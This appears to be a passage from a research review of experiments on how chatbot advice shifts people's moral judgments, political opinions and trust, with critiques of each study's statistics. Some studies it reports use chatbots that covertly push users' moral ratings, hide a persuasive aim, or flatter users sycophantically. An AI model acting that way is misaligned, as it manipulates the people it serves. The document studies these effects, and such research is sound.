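For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed one of these answers to Americans who were considering the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger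 off a bridge.

People's judgments shifted towards the advice whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed "moral advisor". The source made no significant difference, although in the bridge version the advice had somewhat less effect when attributed to ChatGPT, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice, so the result may not apply to people who read less carefully.

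Of these participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. So the shopkeeper's claim that a chatbot didn't influence her vote would be poor evidence that it didn't.

Landes and colleagues used dilemmas that people might really take to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each option. Its case for keeping the promise was that this builds trust, and its case for selling online was that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would probably understand.

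In Study 1, 189 people read advice on six moral dilemmas, either from ChatGPT or from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". They then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). Participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 vs. 51.1 out of 100). They also found him more trustworthy, but only when he recommended the altruistic option.

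However, the philosopher was not significantly more persuasive. People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, depending on the source. On its own, this is weak evidence that the two sources were equally persuasive. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 13 points in one direction to about 9 in the other. The larger limit is nearly the size of the effect of the advice, so the study could have missed a substantial preference for either source.

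Other experiments also support equal influence. Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions much as advice from an expert did, though neither affected every kind of decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to both kinds of advice, and their trust in AI did not explain this openness.

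In four studies, Wolff (2026), *What Should (A)I Do?*, also found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisors. In one study, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful they found it, not by which advisor had given it. In another, human and AI advisors were about equally able to change a decision participants had already made.

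### Sensible advice from an absurd advisor

In Study 2, Landes and colleagues let people become familiar with an AI before it advised them on the test dilemma. The 490 participants first gave their view of the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then used a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers said they were developing and wanted help evaluating. Participants asked it two questions of their own about problems someone might face, then read its advice on another everyday dilemma.

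AdviceAI gave some participants useful advice, while the researchers had instructed it to give others advice that only looked useful. When one person asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, AdviceAI suggested daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

Everyone then saw the original dilemma again, with a recommendation from AdviceAI. The researchers took the recommendation from Study 1, so the useful and the absurd advisor now gave identical advice.

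The absurd answers ruined AdviceAI's reputation. After their own two questions, participants rated its quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. But its next piece of moral advice was just as persuasive. Adding up the estimates in the published table gives the average change in each group:

| Earlier advice | Change after altruistic advice | Change after selfish advice |
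|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

An advisor's total influence is the gap between its two columns, which is 23.78 points for the useful advisor and 29.07 for the absurd one. The difference of 5.29 points appears in the table as −5.29, because the scale counts selfish answers as negative, and it has a standard error of 5.07. Landes and colleagues report that it isn't significant but don't give an interval. It can be calculated from the table:

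extra influence of the absurd advisor = 5.29 ± 1.96 × 5.07 = −4.6 to 15.2 points

The absurd advisor therefore seems to have lost at most 4.6 of 23.78 points, or about a fifth of its influence. The data are also compatible with a gain of more than half. These fractions are approximate because 23.78 is an estimate. Even so, this is much better evidence than the null result in Study 1, and it shows that an advisor can keep most of its influence when trust in it collapses.

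Bad advice reduces trust more when a question has a checkable answer. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw the correct answers accepted an unhelpful chatbot's answer in 56% of disagreements in the first round and 35% in the fourth.

One explanation is that the laptop dilemma contains all the facts needed to resolve it, as does the choice of a bicycle for a familiar commute. A bad record might well matter more when the shopkeeper decides how to vote, because she may have to trust the chatbot for the hospital figures.

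The absurdity of the earlier advice may also have limited its effect. After reading about potted plants, participants may have been impressed by four coherent sentences, or assumed that a fault in an experimental system had cleared up. Their opinion of the absurd advisor recovered to about zero after its sensible answer. It might not have recovered so easily if the earlier advice had been plausible but harmful.

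Study 2 doesn't quite test whether trust carries over from facts to values. The earlier advice was practical or moral, never technical, and lasted only three exchanges. Participants also judged it by how sensible it sounded, because they never saw whether it would have worked, whereas the totals from the shopkeeper's formulas matched her till receipts.

### Reasons, bare recommendations and "good enough"

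If people pay little attention to an advisor's record, they might be weighing the reasons it gives instead. Landes and colleagues tested this in Study 3, with 663 people. AdviceAI first gave all of them useful answers, then recommended the selfish option in the test dilemma.

One group of participants read the same reasons as before. A second group read a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma that made the text as long as the other versions. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels approved of the higher price.

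The recommendation alone made answers 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Adding absurd reasons made answers 7 points more altruistic, the opposite of what was recommended. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI one answer at a time, checking each answer for obvious faults and, if they find none, adopting the recommendation because the AI made it. The researchers compare this to glancing over AI-written code and running it because it "seems good enough". This would explain why a sensible answer persuaded people in Study 2 even after nonsense, and why nonsense did not persuade people in Study 3 even after sensible answers. It would also be the kind of moral deference that troubles Hills, since people would adopt a verdict without coming to understand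 why it is right.

The evidence that reasons add nothing is weaker than the evidence on the advisor's record. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons could have doubled the effect. The results also vary between samples, and the same selfish advice from a useful advisor moved people by 18 points in Study 2.

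Participants could also think of their own reasons for the bare recommendation, because its summary of the dilemma ended with the $300 online offer, and the extra $100 is the main argument for selling online. A fairer test would use a dilemma in which people are unlikely to think of the best reasons on their own.

In *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people advice on a single life-and-death dilemma, with or without a short justification. People were no more likely to accept the advice when it came with a justification, whether the advisor was ChatGPT or a human moral advisor. Willingness to accept moral advice without a justification therefore doesn't seem to be specific to advice from AI.

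The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. On this view, someone torn between two bad options is glad to have the matter settled, and chatbots matter mainly because they can settle so many dilemmas at any hour. This account differs slightly from "good enough" because it depends on people finding the choice unpleasant. It would apply less to the shopkeeper if she enjoys arguing about politics or already leans towards a party.

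Participants' own accounts in Study 3 are misleading about how much the reasons influenced them. They reported that good reasons had made them rethink their answer more than the bare recommendation had, although their answers had changed by similar amounts. They also tended to reject the idea that a recommendation from AdviceAI was in itself a reason to change their minds.

### Whether moral influence lasts

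Landes and colleagues suspect the changes they measured are short-lived, because people who adopt a verdict without thinking much about it may soon drop it. Conversations may have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

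When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so their opinion of the advisor was again no guide to its influence.

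Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation. More seriously, the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The neutral conversations wouldn't reveal this drift, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report further checks that rule the problem out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided it.

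A chatbot may also affect how people approach moral questions in general. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment with about 270 people, some of whom talked to a model built around either moral rules or utilitarian principles. Compared with a control group, those who talked to the rule-based model became more inclined to judge by rules, by 0.77 standard deviations, and those who talked to the utilitarian model became more inclined to judge by consequences, by 0.67 standard deviations. If such shifts last, consulting a chatbot about one dilemma could influence how a person judges later ones without its help.

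### Which moral advisor people choose

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would give the advice. When Park and colleagues let participants choose, 40% of choices went to the chatbot that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The chatbot that matched both the participant's values and the favoured decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%.

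One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. When participants put kindness above achievement, the favourite chatbot recommended staying at home, saying that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as it appeals to something they care about. The birthday example suggests, less flatteringly, that participants may have liked being given a kind reason for doing what suited them. Most participants put caring for others above personal success, so in dilemmas of this kind the opposite decision was usually the self-interested one. The preference seemed stronger in these dilemmas than in those about freedom and security, although that comparison was exploratory.

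The preference disappeared when participants chose a chatbot for new tasks without seeing what it would say. Participants rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about having one draft a message, and 38% about having one act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, so the tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%.

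People with strong values were the most reluctant to use a chatbot. The third of participants who ranked the competing values furthest apart rejected all the chatbots in 17% of choices about consulting and 41% of choices about drafting. For the third who ranked them closest together, the figures were 5% and 16%. If the same holds for politics, committed voters may be less likely to ask a chatbot about their vote.

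Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbots changed participants' minds. Someone might consult the chatbot that disagrees with them out of interest and then do what they had always intended. An experiment that assigns advisors can measure the influence of advice, but it does so on people who might never have asked for it.

### An experiment that would test transfer

None of these experiments gave people technical help before the moral advice. Researchers would have to combine the two in one experiment to find out whether getting good formulas from a chatbot makes the shopkeeper more likely to follow its advice on how to vote.

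1. Participants rate their agreement with statements on several contested questions, mixed in with unrelated ones. They do this about a week in advance, so that they are less likely to remember their answers.
2. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that gets nearly all of a set of spreadsheet problems right or to one that often gets them wrong. Participants see the correct result each time.
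3. The same chatbot gives advice on one of the contested questions. Researchers choose at random whether it argues for or against the statement, and use the same words for both groups.
4. Participants rate the statement again.

If people move further towards moral advice from a chatbot with a good factual record than from one with a bad record, trust has carried over from facts to values. The two chatbots would have to be equally polite and agree with participants equally often, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Otherwise, people might be responding to politeness or agreement rather than to the factual record.

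Some participants who used a good chatbot should get their political advice from what they believe is a different system. If that advice moves them as much as advice from the same chatbot moves the others, their experience has either raised their trust in AI generally or put them in a good mood. Another group should get no advice, to measure how much answers change over a week without it.

Varying the form of the advice could show what kind of trust carries over. Researchers could give some people a verdict with no argument, some an argument that needs no outside facts, and some an argument based on figures such as hospital waiting times. If a good record makes only the argument based on figures more persuasive, people are using the chatbot's record to judge its factual claims. That is partly reasonable, as long as they don't treat its skill with spreadsheets as strong evidence that it knows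 about hospitals. If a good record also makes the verdict alone more persuasive, people are deferring to the chatbot on the contested question itself.

The experiment would have to be large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides a suitable measure, since its British participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot. In that study, conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a fixed message, a gain of 41%, which implies that conversations moved people by about 10 points. If a good technical record added a fifth to that, the difference would be 2 points. Going by the sample that Gallegos and colleagues needed to detect a 3-point difference, detecting this one would take about 1,100 people in each group. A fixed message would probably require more people, because it moves them less, but it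 would ensure that both groups read the same advice.

If the "good enough" account is right, the good and bad chatbots should be about equally persuasive, provided the political advice has no obvious faults. Even then, technical help could still affect political influence, because the shopkeeper might be more likely to ask the chatbot for political advice after it gives her three working formulas, even if she finds that advice no more convincing. Researchers should therefore let another group choose whether to ask the chatbot about the contested question.

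## Experiments on political agreement and trust in facts

Researchers have come closer to testing transfer in the opposite direction, where an advisor's views on values change how much people trust it on facts. For example, if the shopkeeper's chatbot tells her that her party's tax plan is unfair, she may trust its formulas less, even though they are as good as before.

### Help with shapes from political allies

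In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested this with advisors that participants thought were human. American participants tried to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. No rule separated blaps from other shapes, so participants got only about half of them right. Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four "sources" had responded. These were computer programs that the researchers described as earlier participants.

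Each source answered 20 shape questions and 20 political ones. Participants then classified 120 new shapes. For each shape, they chose which of two sources to hear from and could change their answer afterwards. The researchers paid participants $2.50 and promised a performance-based bonus of $2.50 to $7.50, which gave participants a reason to choose accurate sources.

| Source | Agreed on politics | Right about shapes | Share of choices, experiments 1 and 2 | Rated skill at shapes (0–100), experiments 1 and 2 |
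|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 80% | 80% | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 |
| Like-minded, guessing | 80% | 50% | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 |
| Opposed, accurate | 20% | 80% | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 |
| Opposed, guessing | 20% | 50% | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 |

Five of the six possible pairs included an accurate source, so participants who cared only about accuracy could have chosen one 83% of the time. Participants actually chose an accurate source 57% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second, little better than the 50% expected by chance. They chose a like-minded source 63% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

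The 97 people in the first experiment chose the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent (d = 0.37, p = 0.038). Among the 101 people in the second, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance (d = 0.28, p = 0.11). The evidence that politics influenced people's choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outweighed accuracy. In the first experiment, political similarity accounted for 26% of the relevant variation in choices and accuracy for 20%. In the second, the figures were 20% and 12%.

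Participants seem to have believed that sources who shared their politics were better at shapes. Political agreement raised a source's rated skill by 9 to 13 points, while being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised it by only 4 to 7. But politics had less effect on how much people followed a source once they had chosen it. In the second experiment, participants changed their answer in 52% of disagreements with the accurate source who opposed their politics and 45% of disagreements with the like-minded source who was guessing.

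The sample probably inflates the effect of politics. Marks and colleagues kept only participants who could reliably say which sources were more similar to them, which excluded 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. People who hadn't noticed the sources' politics would have had less reason to choose sources on that basis.

The experiments also give some evidence on whether trust carries over from facts to values. Overall, skill at the shape task didn't make a source seem more like-minded. But participants had already seen each source answer 20 political questions, so they didn't need to guess its views from its skill.

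### Economic advice from a moral opponent

Bonomi studied advice on questions closer to real politics, in survey experiments with about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, people first gave their view on abortion. They then read a short argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, either alone or with a statement for or against abortion from the same speaker. Afterwards they said whether they supported joining.

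The argument against the agreement by itself cut support by about 48 percentage points, compared with reading nothing. When the speaker also disagreed with the reader about abortion, it cut support by only about 28 points. The argument for the agreement raised support by about 2 points by itself, but when it came from such a speaker, support was 11 points lower than if people had read nothing. In a second experiment, opponents of a ban on adoption by transgender people were 8 points less likely to support a tax reform when its advocate also endorsed the ban.

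Moral agreement had no clear effect in any of these cases. It raised support for the trade agreement by 2.4 points when the speaker favoured it and lowered it by 0.6 points when the speaker opposed it.

In a follow-up with speakers described as non-partisan, adding an anti-abortion statement made the case for the trade agreement 11 points less persuasive to people who supported abortion rights. The loss disappeared when they read that the two passages came from different speakers, so the abortion statement didn't reduce persuasion just by putting people in a bad mood or reminding them of politics.

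Bonomi found that adding an economic view on trade or tax to a moral message about abortion or adoption did not clearly change how persuasive the moral message was. This is weak evidence about the shopkeeper's chatbot, since the speakers only stated economic opinions and had not shown any skill.

### Why agreement should have helped

If people were treating moral views only as evidence about a speaker's judgement or interests, then agreement should have made the advice more persuasive. Before the speaker mentions abortion, a listener doesn't know whether the speaker is an ally or an opponent. By the rules of probability, the listener's belief in the advice must be an average of the two possibilities:

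belief before = (chance of ally × belief if ally) + (chance of opponent × belief if opponent)

If discovering an opponent lowers the listener's belief, discovering an ally has to raise it, or the average would not come out right. The sizes are linked too. In the follow-up, about 40% of people who guessed the speaker's view on abortion thought the speaker disagreed with them. Suppose that an opponent's advice is 20 points less persuasive, and that opinions follow beliefs closely:

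expected gain from agreement = (0.4 / 0.6) × 20 = 13 points

For the argument against the trade agreement, the measured gain was 0.6 points, and the upper end of the 95% interval was only about 7 points. The simplest Bayesian account therefore predicts too large a gain.

The argument in favour is a less useful test because support had little room to rise. In another part of the study, about 84% of people already supported the trade agreement before reading any argument. The calculation also depends on the 40% figure, which comes from people who had read the case for the agreement. If readers of the case against had expected 80% of speakers to be allies, the predicted gain would be only 5 points, which is consistent with the data. Bonomi accepts that more complicated Bayesian models could also fit.

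Bonomi's preferred explanation is that moral conflict makes people think of themselves as members of a group. The trade policy then starts to look like something the other side supports, and they move away from it. In the model, this adds a term to the listener's ordinary judgement:

log-odds of accepting the advice = log-odds on its merits + (strength of group feeling × how typical the advice seems of one's own side)

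The last quantity is negative when the advice seems typical of the other side. Group feeling is zero unless there is a moral conflict, so disagreement reduces persuasion and agreement leaves it unchanged. This fits the results well, but Bonomi did not measure group feeling or what people thought each side supported.

### Warning people that a chatbot leans against them

A chatbot has no party membership, but people can come to believe that it favours one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when they do. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held and that most academic economists reject. The six beliefs were:

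- the government should balance its budget in hard times, as a household must;
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing;
- each job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen;
- trade deficits cost the country factories and jobs;
- tax cuts pay for themselves;
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens. One was blank. Another had a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, without specifying a direction. A third had a directional warning that training data skewed towards the other party might bias ChatGPT's answers. Republicans read that the data contained a lot of material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and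 Democrats read the same about cable news, X and conservative websites.

The fourth screen added true information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

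Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the directional warning it fell by 0.93 points, a 23% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 9% to 35%). When the warning included Altman's politics it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction (16% to 40%). The general warning about bias had almost no effect. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their belief completely, compared with 22% with the strongest warning. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and so did people with high and low trust in AI.

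People given the strongest warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20). Their trust in chatbots to provide reliable information, the closest of these measures to general trust on facts, fell least, by 0.10 standard deviations. AI labels often lowered ratings without reducing persuasion, but this warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, more than it reduced general trust.

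People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think these people were defending their party's side. However, someone who suspects an advisor is slanted also has good reason to question it more closely.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%, because some people selected for holding a belief fairly strongly would have given a weaker answer the second time anyway. If this accounted for 0.30 of the 1.20 points, for example, the warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90, or 38%. No one in the experiment was told that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the results can't show whether agreement and disagreement affect trust in chatbots as unequally as they affected trust in Bonomi's speakers.

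### Verdicts that suit one side

In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) varied whether an AI's findings suited participants' politics. In three studies, 804 people read about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank managers. In some versions, it flagged a loan manager for rejecting same-sex couples unusually often, a finding that liberals would want someone to act on. In others, it flagged a judge for ruling against polluting companies unusually often, a finding that would appeal more to conservatives.

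People were more willing to act on findings that suited their politics. In the third study, each standard deviation of extra support for gay and transgender rights widened the gap in willingness to act between liberal-friendly and conservative-friendly findings by 0.22 standard deviations, but widened the gap in trust in the AI by only 0.12. Each standard deviation of extra concern for the environment widened the gap in willingness to act by 0.29 standard deviations and had no clear effect on the gap in trust. General attitudes to AI predicted trust better than political agreement did.

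Part of the effect on willingness to act may have nothing to do with the AI. Someone who thinks discrimination against gay couples is worse than favouritism towards them will be more willing to suspend the manager responsible, whoever discovered it. The AI stated no opinions, so participants were reacting to how convenient its findings were. Liberals showed the stronger effect in the first two studies, although Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to. Few participants were conservative, so the comparison is uncertain.

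### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* that a chatbot's politics made little difference. Their 705 American participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one and then rated the headline again. One version of the chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles, while the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and right-wing principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets beforehand, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News.

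In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78. Whether the chatbot seemed to share the person's politics made no difference for false headlines and a negligible difference, on average, for true ones. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other party, where a chatbot that seemed to belong to that party raised trust in the headline less than one nearer the middle did. This is sensible, because a partisan source has a motive to confirm good news for its own side.

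Politics mattered much more when people could choose which chatbot to consult. In the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. As in the experiment with shapes, political similarity influenced which source people consulted more than how closely they followed its answers.

The chatbots were right about most headlines, but people also followed them when they were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about 1 point when a chatbot called it false. These errors weren't assigned at random, so they may have occurred on headlines that were hard to judge.

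A famous name may produce a stronger partisan reaction than a list of outlets. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, or by its rival Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when people knew which chatbot had written the fact-checks, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Grok's reputation probably explains this better than its answers do. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who rated models' answers to contentious questions in 2025 judged Grok's to be the most left-wing.

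Partisans don't reject AI fact-checks in general, either. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw simulated posts endorsing statements by Trump, most of them false. It suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce engagement with such posts.

Disagreeing with a chatbot's politics may do little to protect people from its influence when nobody points out its slant. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties leaned in the direction of their chatbot's slant.

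### Motives compared with authorship

Telling people about a source's politics or purpose has changed persuasion more than telling them the source is an AI. The table shows the change in persuasion compared with the same message or chatbot without that information. The percentages are rough because the experiments used different topics and scales.

| What people learned | Experiment | Change in persuasion |
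|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | +1% |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | +4% |
| AI can be biased, in no stated direction | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −2% |
| The chatbot may lean towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% |
| The same, with its maker's politics | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% |
| The speaker disagrees about abortion (argument against trade agreement) | Bonomi | −42% |
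| The chatbot has instructions to persuade and to hide this aim | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | −50% |

The first three changes could easily be due to chance. An example with invented numbers shows why the others are larger. Suppose a chatbot claims that rent control reduces the supply of affordable homes. If a tenant thinks the chatbot would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, hearing the claim should triple her odds that it is true. If she then learns that the chatbot leans to the right, and decides it would make the claim 60% of the time even if it were false, the claim should raise her original odds by only half.

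An AI label barely changes these numbers. She can tell which statements to doubt from the directional warning, but not from a general warning about bias, because the directional warning affects goal-based trust and identifies the claims she would prefer not to believe.

This reasoning can explain a loss of influence without assuming any group feeling. It also helps explain why the politics of the fact-checking chatbots mattered so little. The chatbots gave a verdict on a specific claim and usually cited at least three sources, and a left-leaning newspaper can still report reliably on whether something happened.

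### Whether agreement earns a chatbot credit on facts

A chatbot that adopts its user's political views might gain credibility on facts without becoming more accurate. None of these experiments tests this directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who had used an agreeable model were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. But they were asked about using it for "similar questions", so their answers don't show whether they would also trust it with a different kind of task, such as working on a spreadsheet.

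Obvious agreement may also reduce trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some users took a chatbot's agreement as a sign that their arguments were strong. Others trusted the chatbot less, and one compared it to a "yes man". People also say they dislike a political slant. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that more users trust models that take a neutral stance.

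Researchers could test the idea by repeating the shapes experiment with one chatbot that shares the participant's politics, one that opposes them and one that declines to discuss politics. The third chatbot is essential because Marks and colleagues, like Hovland and Weiss, had no neutral source, so their like-minded sources may have seemed good only in comparison with the opposing ones.

If Bonomi's asymmetry also holds for chatbots, people would trust the agreeable chatbot no more than the silent one, but more than one that gave its honest opinion and sometimes disagreed with them. The shopkeeper might take her spreadsheets to the agreeable chatbot even if the honest one wrote better formulas.

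## Longer studies, records of use and surveys

Most of the experiments so far took place in a single sitting, with questions that the researchers chose. The shopkeeper has used her chatbot for months, chooses her own questions, and can act on the answers or forget them. Trials lasting days or weeks, records of real conversations, and surveys each capture part of her situation.

### A month with the same chatbot

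In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the last day. The researchers randomly varied how warm the chatbot was and whether it remembered earlier conversations. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policies, which the chatbot argued for.

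They controlled warmth by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of giving it written instructions. Its manner ranged from joking, claiming feelings and acting like a friend to being cold and formal. In simulations, users' requests that it change its manner had little effect.

Each week, participants rated their reliance on the chatbot. The ratings covered whether they had used its information or advice and whether they wished they could ask it about problems between sessions. People with a warm version scored only 2.7 points higher out of 100 than people with a cold one, and found theirs no more helpful. In separate tests, warmer versions were also much more sycophantic.

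The subject of the conversations mattered more. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policies, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Yet people who discussed personal matters rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful. Part of the gap in reliance probably arises because personal advice is easier to act on. Someone who asks about poor sleep can try a suggestion that night, while someone who debates rail ownership may have nothing to act on until the next election. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that people trust chatbots less on politics.

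Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them (83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without memory), but memory had little effect on most outcomes. It moved their view of the chatbot about 3 points from "tool" towards "friend".

The researchers also ran a trial in which 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered further questions about a month later. A single session with a warm version had no clear effect on interest in future AI companionship, whereas a month of conversations with a warm version raised it by 5.8 points. Repetition may explain the difference. But people in the longer trial answered on their last day with the chatbot, and people in the single-session trial answered after a month without it, so some of the single session's effect may have faded.

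### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions of an advisor change from day to day. Their 992 participants had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about relationship topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user.

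In all three groups, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful each day, and became more willing to take its advice. Perceived competence rose by 0.15 standard deviations per session. The same rise would look smaller in most studies, because the standard deviation used here excludes stable differences between people.

Nobody told participants whether the advice was right, so the rise looks more like trust growing through familiarity than trust earned by a record of correct answers. Ratings of the appropriateness of the chatbot's responses stayed flat, so participants don't seem to have simply drifted towards giving higher ratings. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of spending five days thinking about relationships. The rise may not continue for long, since Kirk and colleagues found in the month-long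 trial that people felt less understood by the chatbot each week.

Personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the reduction in that group. The questionnaire group then caught up somewhat.

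After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, participants had become less comfortable asking people. The exception was the questionnaire group, perhaps because a chatbot that draws on a file of personal data seems less like a human confidant.

The trial ended with a different kind of task, in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object and some of its suggestions were impossible. The groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones than the group without personalisation, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance. The task followed five days of advice on another subject, but it doesn't test whether trust carried over, because every group had received that advice.

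### Acting on advice weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, examined whether people acted on advice rather than whether they were willing to take it. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

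Of those who discussed personal matters, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who chatted about hobbies. More than 60% reported following high-stakes advice, as judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

These figures come from participants' own reports, and some people may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. Others may have done what they already intended, although people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts against this explanation. The trial had no human advisors, so it doesn't show that people follow chatbots more readily than they follow friends. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution and filtered out potentially harmful replies, which would have made up 0.09% of the chatbot's messages.

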